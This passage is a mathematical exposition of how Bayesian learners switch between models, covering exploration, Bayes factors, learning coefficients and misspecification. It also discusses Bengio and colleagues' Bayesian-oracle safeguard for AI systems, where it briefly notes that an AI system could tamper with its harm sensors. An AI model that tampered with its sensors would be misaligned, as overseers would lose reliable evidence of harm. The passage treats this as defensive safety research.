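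An agent with a badly placed prior can even abandon a correct model permanently for a false one. In Ba's application to the media, a reader chooses between a left-leaning, a neutral and a right-leaning outlet, and prefers the one that matches their view. The truth is in the middle. The correct model allows for left, middle and right, while a simpler model allows only left and right. But the simpler model exactly predicts what each slanted outlet reports. A reader who holds the correct model but is almost certain that the truth is on the left will read the left-leaning outlet, where the simpler model fits better at first. Ba proves in the online appendix that as this initial certainty approaches 1, so does the probability that the simpler model permanently replaces the correct one.

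An agent may abandon a false model even if the model has a self-confirming equilibrium, because the agent may never reach it. In another of Ba's examples, two tasks each succeed half the time and the threshold is 1.1. The agent's model gives the safe task a success rate of 0.4 and the risky one a rate of 0.5 with good luck or 0.3 with bad luck. The agent starts with even odds on its luck and tries the risky task. A success raises the ratio of the true model to the agent's model to 1.25, so the agent switches. After a failure, it suspects bad luck and moves to the safe task, where it learns nothing more about its luck. The safe task could keep the agent from switching only if the model predicted that task correctly. It doesn't, so evidence against the model builds up until the agent switches. In either case, the agent eventually holds the true model forever.

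### Pessimistic investors and overconfident artists

The 2022 version of Ba's paper applies the theorem to an investor who chooses between one safe asset with a known return and several risky ones. A risky asset's average return depends on the state of the market and on a factor specific to it. The investor is certain about the state of the market, perhaps wrongly, and learns about the asset-specific factors.

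For example, suppose the average return in per cent is the market factor plus a specific factor between −2 and 2. The safe asset returns 3, the true market factor is 5, and the best risky asset returns 6 on average. The investor's fate depends on their view of the market:

- **Below 1:** Even the best possible risky asset seems to return less than 3. The investor buys the safe asset forever and never sees a return that could correct this view.
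- **Between 1 and 8:** The investor can explain the best asset's returns by misjudging its specific factor. Their model can therefore persist even if it is wrong about the market.
- **Above 8:** Even the worst possible risky asset seems to return more than 6. The investor buys risky assets, and the returns disappoint so consistently that no specific factor can explain them. A slightly less optimistic model eventually overtakes this one.

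Extreme pessimism is therefore more durable than extreme optimism, because an optimist's mistaken belief leads to choices that produce evidence against it. Ba notes that the same reasoning applies to a worker choosing between projects and to a pharmaceutical firm choosing between development plans for a drug.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* finds a similar asymmetry in how people judge their own talent. In its model, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of a(a + 0.5). Sales are (a + talent) × demand, plus noise. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1.

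An artist who is sure that their talent is 2 blames disappointing sales on weak demand and puts in less effort. At zero effort, average sales are (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, which is what the artist expects from a talent of 2 and a demand of 1. Zero effort is also the best choice if demand is 1, so the mistake is self-confirming.

An artist who is sure that their talent is 0 can't reach such a resting point. At effort 1, sales average 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4, which makes effort 2 look best. At effort 2, sales average 6, so the artist infers a demand of 3, which makes effort 1 look best. The artist keeps changing effort, and no single level of demand explains all the sales. If the rival model allows for the true talent, the artist eventually abandons the mistaken view, however high the threshold.

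### How much exploration is enough

The obvious remedy is to try the risky option occasionally even when it looks worse under the current model. Suppose that in round t, a learner that holds Q takes the risky option with probability 1/t, decided by an independent random draw. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and by the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum almost surely happen infinitely often. So a learner that held Q forever would almost surely try the risky option infinitely often. A learner that keeps returning to P also tries it infinitely often.

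Each risky attempt is an independent draw with the same success rate, no matter when it takes place. The strong law therefore applies to the sequence of risky attempts. The log of the ratio falls by 0.192 nats per attempt on average, so the ratio goes to zero almost surely and the learner settles on P from either starting point.

If the learner instead explores in round t with probability 1/t², it makes on average at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, exploratory attempts. By the first Borel-Cantelli lemma, a learner that stays on Q almost surely stops exploring. A learner that starts on Q certainly explores in the first round, but it has a 1/2 chance of never exploring again, the same as the chance that the alarm in the earlier example never sounds. A single attempt leaves the ratio at 0.5 or 1.75, and neither is below 1/3, so at least half of the learners that start on Q stay there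 forever.

The table compares four exploration rates over a million rounds, for a learner that takes the safe option whenever it isn't exploring. The evidence is the average fall in the log ratio if P is true. The loss is the average number of successes missed if Q is true, at 0.2 per attempt.

| Chance of exploring in round t | Average attempts | Evidence (nats) | Successes lost if Q is right | Does the ratio go to zero under P? |
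|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Not almost surely |
| 1/t | 14.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | Almost surely |
| 1/√t | 1,999 | 384 | 400 | Almost surely |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1,920 | 2,000 | Almost surely |

If Q is true, a learner that explores at rate 1/t loses fewer than three successes in a million rounds by exploring. If P is true, a learner that never explores loses 0.1 successes per round, or 100,000 over the same period. The loss from exploring is small by comparison, but exploration works slowly. After an attempt in round m, the chance of no further attempt by round n is m/n. The next attempt therefore has an even chance of coming after round 2m, and the average wait for it is infinite. A learner that starts on Q needs at least two attempts to leave, so its average time to adopt P is also infinite, even though it almost surely adopts P eventually.

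A learner that left P after two early failures must lower its log ratio further, by 2.2 nats, which takes at least 11.5 attempts on average. At rate 1/t, it takes about 260,000 rounds to average that many attempts. The average wait for the next attempt is also infinite at this rate, which a fixed timetable avoids. A learner that tries the risky option in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 attempts in a million rounds and never stops trying it.

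### Why an agent may decline to explore

Ba's agent may experiment to learn about the parameters of its current model, but it never experiments to find out which model is better, because it chooses its actions as if it would never switch. Ba considers this most reasonable when the environment is complex and switches are rare. For example, a physicist working with Newtonian mechanics may find it hard enough to run experiments that estimate its parameters, and so may not run others to test it against general relativity. The physicist would still change theories if the ordinary experiments happened to favour general relativity.

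An agent that takes the possibility of switching fully into account may also decline. Suppose a learner gives P a probability p and values a success in the next round at δ times a success now, with δ below 1. One risky attempt costs it 0.2 − 0.3p expected successes. At best, the attempt would reveal for certain which model is true. If that model is P, the learner gains 0.1 successes in every later round, worth 0.1δ/(1 − δ) today. So exploring can't be worthwhile if

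p × 0.1δ/(1 − δ) < 0.2 − 0.3p.

With δ = 0.9, this holds whenever p is below 1/6. A learner that began with even odds and has just abandoned P under a threshold of 10 gives P a probability below 1/11, so it has no reason to check again. With δ = 0.99, the cutoff falls to about 0.02. The learner also stops when p is somewhat above these cutoffs, because a real attempt reveals much less than the whole truth.

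The cutoff stays above zero for any δ below 1, however patient the learner is. If P is true, a long enough finite run of failures will push p below the cutoff, and such a run has positive probability. So even the policy that maximises expected discounted successes doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the true model.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* cites a 2019 result by Battigalli and colleagues that aversion to ambiguity, or caution about uncertain odds, makes a decision maker more likely to get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. Someone who must guarantee convergence therefore has to require the learner to explore, even when the learner would judge an attempt to be a waste.

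## Models with free parameters and more than two candidates

A model in which a coin's bias is unknown assigns a probability to a sequence of tosses only after the learner averages over the possible biases. Averaging produces an ordinary data-generating model, so much of the theory for two fully specified coins still applies. But if the simpler model is true, the Bayes factor goes to zero far more slowly than it does when both coins are fully specified.

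### Averaging over an unknown bias

Write θ for the probability of heads, p_θ for the model of a coin with that bias, and w(θ) for the density of the learner's prior on θ. The marginal likelihood is

m(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) w(θ) dθ,

the average of the probabilities that the different biases give to the data, weighted by the prior. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, a sequence of n tosses with h heads has

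m = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!.

For the sequence heads, tails, heads, the formula gives 1/12, while the fair coin gives 1/8. The formula also makes every number of heads from 0 to n equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1).

After h heads in n tosses, the averaged model gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, which is Laplace's estimate of the bias. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2018) uses this example to show that averaging over a prior and estimating the parameter as data arrive can give identical predictions. The tosses aren't independent under the averaged model, because each one gives information about the bias.

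Suppose the fair coin is true. The averaged model's predictions for the next toss add up to 1, so the next toss multiplies the Bayes factor by a number with mean 1, as it did when the false model had no parameters. The Bayes factor is therefore still a martingale, and by Ville's inequality a learner with switching threshold α leaves the fair coin with probability at most 1/α. Van Der Pas and Grünwald note that this bound holds for a Bayes factor test under any stopping rule if the model being tested is a single distribution.

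This argument fails if the true model is the one with the free parameter. Suppose the bias is 0.6, and the learner tracks the ratio of the data's probability under the fair coin to its probability under the averaged model. After one head, the averaged model gives heads a probability of 2/3. A second head multiplies the ratio by 0.75 and a tail by 1.5, so the mean factor is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.05. The ratio is a martingale only if the bias is drawn from the prior.

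### A fair coin against a coin of unknown bias

If the coin is fair, the ratio of false over true is

Bₙ = 2ⁿ h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!.

A learner might compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, using a uniform prior on the bias. If exactly half the tosses are heads, the Bayes factor for the unknown-bias model against the fair coin is 0.124 after 100 tosses and 0.0125 after 10,000, so a hundred times as many tosses make it only about ten times smaller.

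To see why, compare a bias of ½ + δ with a fair coin on a sequence with half heads. The ratio of their probabilities is (1 − 4δ²)ⁿᐟ², or about e^(−2nδ²). Only biases within roughly 1/√n of one half still fit the data, and the rest of the prior is wasted. Averaging over all the biases gives

Bₙ ≈ ∫ e^(−2nδ²) dδ = √(π/(2n)) ≈ 1.25/√n.

In practice, the number of heads is rarely exactly half. If it is z standard deviations away from half, the ratio is about

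Bₙ ≈ (1.25/√n) × e^(z²/2).

The table shows how unusual the count must be to put the false model ahead.

| Tosses | Ratio with half heads | Counts that put the false model ahead | Probability with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | at least 61 or at most 39 heads | 3.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | at least 5,148 or at most 4,852 heads | 0.3 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | at least 501,828 or at most 498,172 heads | 0.03 per cent |

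For large n, z has roughly a standard normal distribution, so the typical size of e^(z²/2) stays the same while √n grows. The probability that Bₙ exceeds any fixed positive level therefore goes to zero. Since Bₙ almost surely has a limit by Doob's theorem, that limit is zero.

The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest fluctuations of a random sum, also gives a rate. For any c above 1, |z| almost surely stays below c√(2 log log n) from some toss on, so e^(z²/2) stays below (log n)^(c²). At a million tosses, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, so even the largest fluctuations don't reverse the decline.

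The evidence again grows only like log n because the two models' predictions move closer together. Laplace's estimate typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√n, much like the fading coin with gaps of 0.4/√n.

A high threshold therefore causes a long delay for a learner that starts on the unknown-bias model. If half the tosses are heads, the learner adopts the fair coin after about 156 tosses at a threshold of 10, and after about 15,700 at a threshold of 100. The number of tosses needed grows with the square of the threshold, whereas for two fully specified coins it grows with the logarithm.

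If the learner used the bias that fits best instead of averaging over biases, the ratio would be about e^(z²/2), without the factor of 1/√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, it would almost surely exceed any threshold at some point. The learner would then switch away from the fair-coin model and never switch back, because the best bias always fits at least as well as one half. Ba proves a general version in the online appendix, showing that if the learner compares models by their best-fitting parameters and a rival may contain any number of distributions, no model can persist against every rival, however high the threshold.

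### When the coin is biased

Now suppose the coin has some other bias θ, so that the fair-coin model is false. If the share of heads is θ, the log of the ratio of the fair coin to the averaged model is about

−n D(θ‖½) + ½ log n − ½ log(2πθ(1 − θ)),

where D(θ‖½) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per toss. The first term eventually dominates, so the ratio falls exponentially. For the bent coin with θ = 0.75, it falls below 1/1,000 after about 70 tosses if three quarters of them are heads. A learner that knew the bias in advance would need about 53. A fair coin with half heads would need about 1.6 million tosses to give equally strong evidence for the fair-coin model.

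If the bias is small, however, the ½ log n term matters for a long time. With a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the averaged model doesn't move ahead until about 24,000 tosses. By then, the number of heads is so far from half that a fair coin would land at least as far away, in either direction, in only about one run in 500.

Van Erven and colleagues call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. They compared two models of the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one predicting each character from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The richer model then predicted better but did not overtake the simpler one in total until about character 310,000, so for roughly 210,000 characters the Bayes factor favoured the model that was predicting worse.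 To remedy this, they put a prior on sequences of models instead of single models, so that the learner can switch as soon as the richer model begins to predict better. They prove that this method also settles on the true model, under slightly stronger conditions.

Van Erven and colleagues state the usual consistency theorem for nested models, where the larger model contains the smaller one, assuming that the prior on the larger model gives the smaller one probability zero. If the truth lies in the larger model, the Bayes factor almost surely selects that model for all parameter values "except for a subset" of prior probability zero.

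For the coin, the exception is a bias of one half. The larger model allows this value, but if it is the true bias, the learner settles on the smaller model. This is hardly a failure, since the smaller model is also true and describes the coin more precisely.

The exception comes from the averaging in the proof. The fair-coin model and the averaged model are mutually singular, so some set A of infinite sequences has probability 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The averaged model's probability for A is the average of p_θ(A) over the prior. Since p_θ(A) is never greater than 1, this average can equal 1 only if p_θ(A) = 1 for almost every θ, but not necessarily for every one.

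"Almost every" here depends on the learner's prior. If the larger model allows every bias but its prior covers only 0.6 to 0.9, every bias outside that range counts as an exception. If the coin's bias is 0.52, this learner will settle on the fair coin, because 0.5 is closer to 0.52 than any bias the prior covers. Anyone relying on such a theorem should therefore check that the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the parameter values that matter.

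### Two models that both contain the truth

When the coin is fair, both models contain the truth. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the log of the Bayes factor, divided by n, then goes to zero, because any other limit would give infinitely more support to one of two correct models. But one correct model can gain infinitely more support even when this limit is zero. In the coin example, the Bayes factor is 1.25/√n, which also goes to zero, though not exponentially.

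In October 2026, Jin proved which of two correct models wins in such cases. The answer depends on how much room each model has near the truth. Let K(θ) be the divergence of parameter value θ from the truth, minus the smallest divergence the model can achieve. Around a best-fitting value, let V(r, ε) be the volume of parameter values within distance r that have K(θ) ≤ ε. The local learning coefficient is

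λ = lim (r → 0) lim inf (ε → 0) log V(r, ε) / log ε.

Roughly, the volume of values that fit almost perfectly shrinks like ε^λ. A model's learning coefficient is the smallest λ among its best-fitting values.

After n observations, a parameter value's likelihood relative to the best fit is about e^(−nK(θ)). Values with K(θ) far above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing to the marginal likelihood, and the remaining values fill a volume of about n^(−λ). If two models have coefficients λ₁ < λ₂, the Bayes factor of the second against the first is n^(λ₁−λ₂), up to powers of log n, so an agent using the threshold rule almost surely settles on the first model, regardless of the threshold or the starting model. Jin's proof assumes independent data that the agent's actions don't affect, and priors with smooth, positive densities.

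For the coin, K is about 2δ², so the biases that fit within ε form an interval of width proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. Jin's theorem excludes models without free parameters, but treating the fair coin as the limiting case with λ = 0 gives n^(−1/2), the rate found above.

The learning coefficient depends on more than the number of parameters. In one of Jin's examples, a worker tries to explain her unsuccessful career in terms of her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. She observes two noisy outcomes with means q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a constant between 0 and 1. The true means are both zero. She can explain this by zero ability, whatever her circumstances, or by ability and circumstances that both equal d.

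Suppose the learner compares a model that allows only low values of her ability with one that allows only high values. Each model has two parameters and can fit the data perfectly. The low-ability model does so along a line, and the parameter values close to that line form a strip with area proportional to √ε. The high-ability model does so only at a single point, and the values close to it form a disc with area proportional to ε. The models' coefficients are these exponents of ε, 1/2 and 1. She settles on the low-ability model because its coefficient is smaller, even though the other model fits equally well.

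The result holds for all smooth, positive priors, but it is less general than it seems because the choice of parameter also matters. Suppose a model's probability of heads is 0.5 + θ³/4, with θ uniform from 0 to 1. Many values of θ give a nearly fair coin, and the learning coefficient is only 1/6. If the coin is fair, this model beats the one with a uniform prior on the bias. Its own prior on the bias has infinite density at one half. We can make the coefficient as small as we like by choosing a higher power of θ, so no model in Jin's setting can persist against every possible rival.

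If the coefficients are equal, the priors can determine the outcome. For two models that differ only in their priors and have a single best-fitting value, the Bayes factor converges to the ratio of the prior densities at that value. If the true bias is 0.75, a prior with density 2θ has 1.5 times the density of a uniform prior at that value. The Bayes factor therefore converges to 1.5, and a learner with a threshold of 2 may settle on either model.

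### More than two candidates

Adding a finite number of rival models doesn't prevent eventual convergence if each rival's ratio to the true model goes to zero. Each ratio has a last toss at which it exceeds a given level. Because there are finitely many rivals, one of these tosses is the latest, and after it no ratio exceeds that level.

This argument fails for an infinite list. Suppose the learner compares the fair coin with a separate model for every rational bias, and switches to the model with the highest ratio whenever that ratio exceeds its threshold. If the coin is fair, each rival's ratio goes to zero. But the observed share of heads is always rational, so some rival always matches it exactly, and that rival's ratio to the fair coin is about e^(z²/2). With a threshold of 10, the highest ratio is above the threshold at any given late toss with a probability of about 3 per cent. This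 happens infinitely often, so the learner keeps leaving the fair coin. It also eventually leaves any wrong bias, because the evidence against that bias grows without limit, and so it almost surely never settles.

A finite list can also cause permanent damage when the learner's actions affect its data. In Ba's example, an agent with a threshold of 10 operates a machine that produces one of 12 equally likely outcomes. The agent loses 12 if outcome 1 occurs and nothing otherwise. The machine has two settings, one free and one with a small fee, and neither affects the outcomes. The agent starts with the true model and uses the free setting.

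Each of the 12 outcomes has a rival model that gives it a probability of about 11/12 or more under the free setting. Every rival also overstates the chance of outcome 1 under that setting. Whatever the first outcome is, one rival fits it about 11 or 12 times as well as the true model, so the agent switches to that rival. The agent then pays the fee because it believes this will make outcome 1 less likely. Under the paid setting, all the models make the same correct predictions, so the ratios never change again and the agent keeps paying a fee that brings it no benefit.

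The construction works whenever the number of rivals, K, is greater than α + 1. Ba shows that a threshold α above K prevents the problem, because by Ville's inequality the probability that any rival's ratio to the true model ever exceeds α is at most K/α. With 12 rivals and a threshold of 20, an agent that starts on the true model has at least a 40 per cent chance of never leaving it. Ba's earlier characterisation of the models that can persist then applies.

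Averaging the 12 rivals into one model with equal weights protects the agent better. After the first outcome, the combined model's ratio to the truth is 1.92 if that outcome is 1, and 0.92 otherwise. This ratio is a single martingale, so the bound stays at 1/α however many rivals are averaged. Ba cites this penalty for including many possibilities as an advantage of the Bayes factor.

Ba's agent nevertheless compares its models separately. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* defends this by citing Leonard Savage's view that Bayesian reasoning suits only "modest little worlds". People can hardly be expected to assign precise probabilities to world views as different as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy.

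### A lower bound on the true theory's posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a probabilistic lower bound on the true theory's posterior probability, even when the list of theories is infinite. The bound is meant for AI systems that must avoid harmful actions without knowing which theory of the world is true. It assumes that the list is countable and includes the true theory, with positive prior probability. For any d between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − d, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below d times its prior probability.

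The proof takes the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which is

1/Pr(true | data) = (1/Pr(true)) × Σ Pr(j) Pⱼ(data) / P(data),

where P is the true theory and the sum runs over every theory j on the list. The sum divided by P(data) is the Bayes factor of the average of all the theories against the true one. It starts at 1 and is a martingale or supermartingale under the true theory, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/d with probability at most d.

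This argument doesn't require observation richness. The observations may depend on one another, and two theories may make identical predictions forever. Under these weaker assumptions, the true theory's posterior may not rise at all. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior almost surely converges to 1 if the observations are independent and identically distributed and the theories are all distinct. The bound is uninformative for a continuum of biases under a uniform prior, because each bias has prior probability zero.

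In their experiment, an agent chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on an unknown string of ten binary digits. All 1,024 possible strings have the same prior probability. With d = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true string's posterior never falls below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000.

To use the bound as a safeguard, the system ranks its theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction a of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If a is smaller than d times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set forever with probability at least 1 − d. The system can then reject any action that is too dangerous under at least one theory in the set.

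In the experiment, a reward above a certain level made the machine explode. When a was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but reward was low. When a was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The guarantee at d = 0.05 requires a to be below 1 in 20,000, at the very cautious end of this range. It also assumes exact posterior probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues list computing them efficiently as an open problem.

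They also discuss a pair of theories that the data may never separate. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the system's sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, the two agree on every observation, and both remain in the set with high probability if a is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the system can use it to avoid a first instance of tampering. But if the sensors ever fail, the records will favour the second theory, because they show only what the sensors registered.

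## When neither model is true

The convergence proofs assumed that one of the two models produced the data. When neither did, the learner settles on whichever model is less wrong, and if the two are equally wrong, it may never settle. This can happen when a coin lands heads half the time and the learner's only models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. A large sample doesn't fix the problem. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, calls a misspecified model more troublesome than a misspecified prior, because the prior's influence fades as the data grow.

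### The less wrong model wins

Write G for the true distribution of one observation. P and Q are now two models that both differ from G. The mean of log(Q/P) under G is the difference between the two divergences from the truth, so for independent observations and finite divergences the strong law gives

(1/n) log Bₙ → D(G‖P) − D(G‖Q) almost surely.

If P has the smaller divergence, the ratio goes to zero exponentially and the learner settles on P. When P = G, the first term is zero, which gives the earlier result.

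"Closer" here means only that the divergence is smaller. If a coin lands heads 10 per cent of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.01 is numerically nearer the truth than one that gives it 0.25. But the first model has a divergence of 0.144 nats and the second 0.072, so the learner settles on the second. The first model's divergence is larger because heads turn up ten times as often as it predicts. The closer model can also be the worse guide to action. If a coin lands heads 45 per cent of the time, the learner prefers a model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 to one that gives it 0.1. It then bets on heads at every toss, although the rejected model would have led it to bet on tails, the more likely outcome.

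When neither model is true, the bounds on switching no longer apply. Ville's inequality requires the next factor to have a mean of at most 1 under the true distribution G, but that mean is now Σ G(x)Q(x)/P(x), which can exceed 1. For a fair coin and models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is ½ × 3/2 + ½ × 2/3 = 13/12, whichever model is in the numerator. A threshold of 10 therefore no longer guarantees that the chance of leaving the better model is below one in ten.

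Nearly correct models can also fail when the observations carry little information. Frick, Iijima and Ishii show in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* that where learning is slow, vanishingly small errors can produce extreme failures. The fading coin with a heads probability of 0.5 + 0.4/√n is similarly sensitive. If every actual probability is 0.001 lower, the fading-coin model is almost exactly right, but a fair-coin model is closer at every toss after the 40,000th and, on average, takes the overall lead after a little over two million tosses.

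### Berk's result and Shalizi's extension

A model with free parameters contains many distributions that could be the closest to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that for independent data, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the asymptotic carrier, which is the set of parameter values with the smallest divergence from the truth among those the prior covers. This set may contain several values, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to a fixed distribution over them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

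One exception is a linear regression that assumes constant noise when the actual noise varies. The posterior can then fail to settle on the closest parameter value, although the averaged predictions may still converge. Fuchs (2026) cites this example, from work by Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends Berk's result to dependent data. The divergence per observation gives way to a divergence rate, h(θ), which is the limit of the average log ratio of the true probability to the model's, divided by n. The theorem says that a set of parameter values loses all its posterior probability if its smallest rate is above the smallest rate available anywhere. The main assumptions are:

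- For every θ, the log ratio of the model's probability to the true one, divided by n, converges almost surely to −h(θ).
- The prior doesn't put all its weight on values with an infinite rate.
- There is a growing sequence of sets of parameter values on which this convergence is uniform and fast enough. The prior probability outside these sets shrinks exponentially, at more than twice the smallest rate.
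- The best rate within these sets approaches the best rate overall, and the same holds inside any set with positive prior probability.

The last two assumptions keep the prior from favouring models that fit well for a long time by accident and then fail. Shalizi admits that the speed condition is "awkward to check". Mildner's counterexample to another part of the theory is a further reason to be careful with models that have parameters. For two fixed models, the first assumption is enough. Subtracting one limit from the other shows that (1/n) log Bₙ converges to h(P) − h(Q) if both are finite.

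Shalizi's example is a binary source that repeatedly emits either a zero or a pair of ones, with equal probability, so ones always come in blocks of even length. A model that looks back only a fixed number of symbols can't reproduce this, because in a long run of ones those symbols don't determine whether the count so far is odd or even. The best model with independent symbols has a divergence rate of 0.174 nats per symbol, and the best one that uses the previous symbol has a rate of 0.144. A learner comparing these two settles on the second, as the log Bayes factor in its favor grows by an average of 0.031 nats per symbol.

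If the list includes models with every length of memory, those with longer memories keep doing better, and the posterior keeps moving towards them. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (Choi, Spencer and Miller, 2026) reports the same drift in real measurements. When mixtures of bell curves were fitted to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, the posterior moved towards mixtures with more and more curves as the sample grew from 40 to 4,000.

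When the learner's actions affect its data, they also affect which model is closest to the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that beliefs follow the models that are closest given the mix of actions so far, and that this mix may never settle. Suppose two tasks each succeed half the time. One model gives them success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.5. The learner chooses the task that its current model rates at 0.7, so it always collects evidence against that model. If it switches models when the Bayes factor reaches 10 in favor of the other one, it keeps switching forever, every 53 to 65 rounds on average.

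### A fair coin and two equally wrong models

Now suppose the coin is fair and the models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Both models have a divergence of 0.0204 nats from the true distribution, so the log ratio has no drift. Each head moves it by log 1.5 towards the 0.6 model, and each tail moves it back by the same amount. This is a symmetric random walk, which almost surely reaches every level infinitely often, so the learner never settles on either model.

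With a threshold of 10, the learner switches models when the rival is six tosses ahead, since 1.5⁵ is 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is 11.4. To switch back, it needs a net 12 tosses the other way. The probability of waiting more than n tosses is about 9.6/√n when n is large. The median wait is a little over 300 tosses, but about one wait in ten lasts more than 10,000 and about one in a hundred more than a million. The average wait is infinite, because the sum of 1/√n over all n is infinite.

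Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate how often a learner with even prior odds remains in doubt. Both posterior probabilities stay above 1 per cent only when the number of heads is within five of an even split, which covers 11 possible counts. The table shows their figures alongside the average number of switches at a threshold of 10.

| Tosses | Chance that neither model has a posterior above 0.99 | Average number of switches so far |
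|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2 per cent | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 per cent | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 per cent | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 per cent | 66 |

When two models are equally wrong, the learner is almost certainly very confident in one of them after a million tosses, but it will later abandon that model. A long period without a switch is no evidence that the learner has settled. By the arcsine law for random walks, in about 41 per cent of long runs the learner favours one model for at least nine tenths of the tosses.

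A tie like this could easily occur in a clinical trial. Fuchs proposes comparing "no effect" with "the smallest effect that matters" and stopping when either reaches a posterior probability of 0.95. If 40 per cent of patients recover untreated and the smallest effect that matters would raise this to 60 per cent, a treatment with a true recovery rate of 50 per cent produces exactly this random walk. The trial stops after 64 patients on average. Half the time, it ends with a posterior probability of at least 0.95 for an effect twice as large as the real one.

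### A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time

If the true probability is 0.51, the 0.6 model is closer, with a divergence of 0.0166 nats against 0.0247 for the other model. The log ratio drifts towards the 0.6 model by 0.0081 nats per toss on average, and the learner almost surely settles on it. At that rate, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 852 tosses, compared with about 53 for the bent coin. The exact average is 900, because the ratio moves in whole steps and reaches those odds only when heads lead by 18.

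Chance dominates for much longer than that. After 852 tosses, the 0.6 model's average lead is 6.9 nats, but the standard deviation of the log ratio is 11.8, and the 0.4 model is still ahead in 27 per cent of runs. In about a third of runs, the worse model is the first to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. If the 0.6 model were true, Ville's inequality would limit this to at most one run in a thousand.

A learner with a threshold of 10 that starts on the 0.6 model has a 0.79 probability of leaving it at least once, and leaves it 2.1 times on average. If the 0.6 model were true, the average would be at most 0.10.

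Yang and Zhu study a similar near-tie, in which the coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth, but the ratio favours the 0.6 model whenever more than 51 per cent of the tosses are heads, which often happens by chance. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of data sets. The probability of such an error is above 1 per cent at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The error doesn't occur when both models are wrong in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

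### Overconfident evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA often give one tree a posterior probability close to 100 per cent, even when different analyses of the same species support conflicting trees. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, of five great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions.

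They simulated DNA for four species that had all split from one ancestor at once, a "star tree". The learner had to choose among the three trees that group the species into pairs, and none of these groupings is right. The simulated DNA changed faster at some positions than at others, but the analysis assumed one rate throughout. Because of this error, each tree fits best with a short internal branch that doesn't exist. The trees therefore make different predictions but are equally wrong, like the two coin models.

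In simulations with 1,000 data sets at each sequence length, one tree had a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 8 per cent of the data sets with the shortest sequences, rising to 97 per cent of those with the longest. The theory predicts that each tree is favoured a third of the time.

In another simulation, one of the paired trees was true, but its internal branch was very short. The analysis again assumed a single rate, so the model with the true tree was only slightly less wrong than the others.

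| DNA positions | True tree has a posterior below 1 per cent | A wrong tree has a posterior above 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| 10,000 | 25.0 per cent | 16.6 per cent |
| 100,000 | 10.2 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayes factor eventually favors the true tree, but a biologist would be about four times as likely to reach a confident wrong answer with 10,000 positions as with 1,000.

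Yang and Zhu take seriously the objection that the user is at fault for leaving the true model off the list, but they reply that an inference method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. Adding the star tree would solve the problem in the first simulation, just as adding a fair-coin model would for the coin. However, biologists may find the star tree's simultaneous splits implausible, and the results would then depend heavily on the prior.

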